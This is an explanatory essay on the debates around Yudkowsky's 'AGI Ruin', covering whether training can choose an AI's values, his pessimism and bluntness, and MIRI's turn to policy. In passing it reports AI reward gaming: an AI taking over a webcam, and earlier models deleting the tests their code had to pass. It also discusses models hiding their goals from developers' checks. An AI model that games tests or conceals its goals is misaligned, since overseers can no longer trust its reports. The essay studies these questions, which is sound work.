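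His most detailed exchange concerns item 19 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that no known training method can make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs or reward. For example, if developers reward an AI whenever a webcam shows a happy scene, the AI might learn to care about happy people, or only about what the webcam shows. It could satisfy the second aim by taking control of the camera.

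Turner replied under Christiano's post that such learning is possible because people do it. A child's brain receives only sensations and fairly crude reward signals, but the child comes to care about dogs and parents, not just the sight of them. These values also survive big changes in understanding. Children still like animals after learning that animals are made of cells, and physicists who describe the world with equations still love their families. Turner concluded that the genome must somehow produce values about real things, and that researchers could study how.

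Another commenter replied that Turner had addressed whether a mind can care about something outside itself, but not whether someone can choose what that will be. The commenter said that nobody chose what humans would value, and that if evolution counts as the chooser, it failed, because people don't generally aim to leave as many descendants as possible. Turner objected that human values are predictable, since parents don't seriously wonder whether their child will grow up to care about door hinges. He added that evolution could hardly have made our ancestors value genetic fitness when they had no concept of it. The commenter accepted that the process is predictable, but said that AI developers also need to be able to steer it.

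Turner then asked whether the point was that developers must be able to direct an AI's values towards a target they choose, such as dogs, rocks or cooperating with humans, and the commenter said yes. This leaves item 19 weaker than it first sounds. *AGI Ruin* had already granted that humans ended up caring about their surroundings "at least partially", so both sides agree that learning can produce such values. They still disagree about how hard it will be to choose those values, and experiments on existing models can help answer that.

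### The argument in 2026

A re-evaluation of *AGI Ruin* posted on LessWrong in April 2026 took up the same question. Its author compared item 19 to the complaint that language models "just" predict the next word. A commenter objected that this attacked a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, and the author agreed to remove the passage.

Another commenter pointed out that earlier models sometimes deleted the tests their code was supposed to pass, which hid any failures, and that newer models did this less often. This suggests that developers can shift a model's aims from appearing to succeed towards actually succeeding. Critics answered that current models still often seem to aim for apparent success, and that nobody can yet check their ultimate goals. The improvement shows that training can change the behaviour, but some of the same evidence would appear if models had learned to cheat less visibly.

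The re-evaluation also defended Christiano's view of gradual progress. Its author accepted that GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model at the time, was harder to align than GPT-3 from 2020, but argued that nobody had needed a single method that worked on both. Developers only had to get from each model to the next. The author also said that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky expected had not arrived, even though AI was already doing a lot of work in AI research, and that the timing of any such jump would decide how much useful alignment work people could get from AI before it happened.

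Those who disagreed said that weaker models passing tests is little evidence about models that can hide their goals. One argued that Anthropic's checks for hidden goals rely heavily on its models being unable to conceal them well, so the same test result becomes weaker evidence as models get better at concealment. This commenter interpreted the company's own reports as showing that its grounds for confidence were already shrinking, before any model could take over the work of improving AI.

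This objection is stronger than the comparison with password files, because it identifies an assumption in the developers' case for safety and gives a reason it may soon be false. It counts against treating a run of good test results as proof, but not against alignment research on current systems, because researchers need models they can still catch lying in order to develop tests that would work on better liars.

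## Do his pessimism and bluntness do harm?

Yudkowsky doubts that most alignment research will work, and he has said so in terms that many of the people doing it found insulting. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he was asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community and answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless against a superintelligence. He had some praise for two people. He said Christiano's foundational ideas were "all wrong", but that he was one of the few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He expected Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, to get "far too little done far too late", but considered him exceptional for working towards anything important at all.

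*AGI Ruin* has much the same tone. Yudkowsky introduces it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which he published because he had repeatedly failed to write a better one. Near the end he says that other people couldn't have written such a list, and takes this as a sign that they probably won't contribute much. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disagrees, saying that the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, built from points people had already made, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize writing one. A researcher commenting on Christiano's post called Yudkowsky's standard "insane", since nobody expects people to discover climate change for themselves before they can help to limit it.

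### "Death with Dignity"

The complaint about morale is mostly about a post from 1 April 2022 titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". In it Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had almost no chance of solving alignment and should try to die with more dignity. Because of the date, readers couldn't tell how much of it he meant. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. Only five MIRI researchers had responded to a survey the colleague ran a year earlier, and they put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

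Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% (odds of 1:999 to 1:499) adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67% (1:1 to about 2:1). Someone who expects humanity to die can therefore still do work that adds dignity, without having to believe that the work will succeed.

The post was partly a warning against wishful thinking. Some people reason that everyone will die unless alignment turns out to be easy in some particular way, and then plan as if it will. Yudkowsky agrees that events may surprise him, but he thinks people who bet on one miracle will be badly placed to use a different one. Christiano accepts this, and writes that even if alignment is easy, people who assume so will probably guess wrong about what makes it easy. He too recommends maximising the log-odds.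 Yudkowsky also told readers not to lie or act unethically out of desperation.

Counting in bits also helps people who disagree about the danger to agree about the value of research. One commenter, who put the risk at 20%, imagined a breakthrough that would halve it to 10%. Yudkowsky might think the same breakthrough had reduced the risk from 99% to 98%. Both changes roughly double the odds of survival, multiplying them by 2.25 on the commenter's view and 2.02 on Yudkowsky's.

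This measure can mislead people who are unsure how bad things are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity's prospects of survival are 0.1%, and a 10% chance that they are 50%. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit in either case, but about 95% of what it adds to the overall chance of survival comes from the more hopeful case. It would therefore make sense to prefer projects that work best if the pessimists are wrong, but counting bits gives no reason to prefer them. Another commenter raised this objection in general terms.

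Most of the objections were to the word "dignity". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he finds the framing "demotivating and depressing", and so a bad way to maximise them. He prefers "play to your outs", a card-game strategy in which a losing player chooses the moves that win if the right card turns up. One reader objected that nobody fights as hard for dignity as for a future they want. Another suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the argument unchanged.

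Readers reacted very differently. One said the post had made them cry, and asked how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another said it had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do and they should try to solve alignment themselves. A third decided to reorient their life. The colleague at MIRI, who liked both the post and the angriest reply to it, advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. These accounts are good evidence that the post hurt some readers and motivated others, but they don't show which group was larger, or whether anyone inspired by it went on to do useful work.

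Some readers simply adopted his conclusion. One wrote that if Yudkowsky and MIRI thought this was the most likely future, the reader did too, because MIRI's reasoning seemed so good. This kind of deference, which Garfinkel argued against two months later, could do harm even if it discouraged nobody.

Others wanted to know what to do next. One commenter said that Yudkowsky seemed to expect nearly every approach to fail but had not said what researchers should do instead, which left some of them feeling "hung out to dry". When someone asked him in 2021 how he would reassign the field's researchers, his first thought was "I don't know." His colleague offered more concrete suggestions, including finding AI techniques that are easier to understand and building teams that could run large machine-learning experiments if a promising idea appeared.

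### Why did critics keep their disagreements private?

An argument about his manner took place in the comments under Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*. The researcher who had made the climate comparison said he had privately written his own list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out, and was pleased that much of it matched Christiano's. Both men wrote that Yudkowsky was too confident about a sudden leap in AI ability, was too pessimistic about interpretability, and had not seriously engaged with the most promising approaches to alignment.

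Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano voiced his. He thought the same thing had happened among pessimists, where the tone of discussion changed quickly "once I came right out and was first to say everybody's dead". He said that if people who disagreed with him were also holding back, they needed to start talking, especially if they thought they had solutions.

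Several people told Yudkowsky that he was part of the reason others didn't speak up. One said he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader. This commenter argued that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post calling other people's attempts ineffective and distracting, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the "noise" or look stupid. The commenter thought that most readers, apart from a few established figures such as Christiano, would conclude that they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution.

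Yudkowsky found this hard to reconcile with what the researcher had done. He thought someone so discouraged would hardly write a list of disagreements with him, so anyone who wrote one and didn't publish it was probably afraid of other people's reactions as well as his. Another commenter answered that this is what happens when a leader sets "a norm of condescending to inquirers". They quoted a reply Yudkowsky had given someone that April, which began "As a minor token of how much you're missing", and said that even if he didn't answer a question that way himself, someone who had learned from him would. They thought the whole site had become more hostile since "Death with Dignity".

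One participant agreed that many people felt this way but said the technical problem mattered more. When he noticed himself worrying about his status, he tried to treat Yudkowsky as a source of claims that might or might not be true. Others objected that advice to ignore social pressure does nothing to remove it, and one said that ideas that contradicted Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard on LessWrong. The first participant clarified that he was describing a way to think for himself, not a solution. He blamed the bad incentives partly on "Eliezer's condescension and rudeness" and partly on other failures, such as users jointly arguing their way back to the conclusion that Yudkowsky must be right.

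Other people had more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. One said they had plenty of unpublished notes on alignment, but were still learning and didn't want to dilute the discussion. They guessed that reasons like these mattered more than fear of contradicting a high-status person, and thought the LessWrong community was good at showing that it valued well-made criticism. Another had read *AGI Ruin* and rejected its whole account of how an AI comes to have values, but hadn't written up their objections because they didn't expect doing so to be useful.

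The exchange shows that some people felt silenced, and that at least one list of serious criticisms stayed private until Christiano published his. It doesn't show how often this happened or how much Yudkowsky caused it. The thread could understate the problem because people who never comment are missing from it, or overstate it because a thread about why people keep quiet attracts those with a grievance. One commenter recommended anonymous surveys, which could give a better answer. The same commenter suggested that leaders arrange regular informal talks so that juniors don't have to start a difficult conversation. Another participant set up a thread for half-baked safety ideas.

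Public disagreement did become easier to find. A later reviewer of Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* wrote that the post, and the many people who responded with their own views, had made beliefs in the field more transparent. Yudkowsky had asked for this, but it also fits his critics' account, since people spoke up after someone of Christiano's standing had done so.

### The case for bluntness

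In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky argues that people come slightly closer to surviving if they can "talk about these matters plainly", even though some who overhear may panic or do something unhelpful. His colleague at MIRI added that high and low estimates of p(doom) should meet the same standard of evidence, since both are claims about the world. If only pessimists have to consider the effect of their words, everyone else will get a falsely cheerful picture of what researchers believe. Several people upvoted the post for these reasons, including one who disagreed with it and put the chance of success at about 30%.

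Some readers trust Yudkowsky because he is rude. One said they would go to him first for an opinion on their plans because he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive, which they thought made him more likely to recognise a good idea from an unknown person. This is a reasonable way to judge whether he is sincere, but it is little help in judging whether he is right. A sincere person can also frighten away unknown researchers who have good ideas.

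A reader told Christiano that more measured writing lacks the urgency of *AGI Ruin*, and guessed that the list was doing more good than harm despite the panic it caused. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had an impact on readers that he himself did not, and that a good chance of everyone dying warranted some urgency. He could see a case for and against the more extreme tone and was not sure of its overall effect. Another reader had expected Christiano to put the risk anywhere from 30% to 90%, and was relieved that he put it at only 20%. This reader knew several people who had been "pretty down" after reading Yudkowsky's recent posts.

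One commenter said the problem with these posts was that they were "actively insulting to the reader", not that they were pessimistic, and that an editor could simply take the insults out. The arguments for candour don't justify the insults, because Yudkowsky could say that everyone will probably die without also saying that his readers are unlikely to help.

### Persuading the public

Yudkowsky's manner matters more now that MIRI's plan depends on persuading people outside the field. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. It called candid and honest communication a good default, and a way to get politicians and the public to consider ideas they would otherwise rule out. MIRI (2024) explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful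 that governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In the strategy update, MIRI also wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky and his colleagues were therefore hard on their own work too, which counts against the idea that he is harsh only about other people's.

The new strategy is close to something Christiano had defended in 2022. Yudkowsky then hoped a careful developer would carry out a pivotal act. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he didn't advocate this and used it only to show how much power such an act would take. Christiano objected that a company with so much power could impose whatever world order it liked, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy work probably wouldn't bring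 about such strict controls, but he rated its chances much higher than Yudkowsky rated humanity's chances of survival. If Christiano was right, Yudkowsky's pessimism about politics could have done more damage than his insults, by steering people towards plans that governments would have good reason to stop.

Commenters in 2022 disagreed about how well Yudkowsky persuades people. One said that their brother had dismissed the risk from AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a "culty" following. Another thought that far fewer people would be convinced there was a problem without Yudkowsky, and a third said that he was extremely good at attracting attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. All three could be right. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with its unhedged title, brought his style to a much larger audience in 2025, and MIRI said it had never tried anything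 like the book and its publicity before.

A halt would probably need the help of other researchers, even though a book can attract attention without it. Governments considering a halt would ask technical experts whether the danger was real and how to check that companies were complying, and many of those experts do the kind of work that Yudkowsky calls noise. If they conclude that MIRI holds them in contempt, they have less reason to support its proposal, even if they agree about the danger. But contempt for their work doesn't necessarily turn them against restraint. Yudkowsky called Christiano's ideas "all wrong" in 2021, and five years later Christiano was urging developers to hold back.
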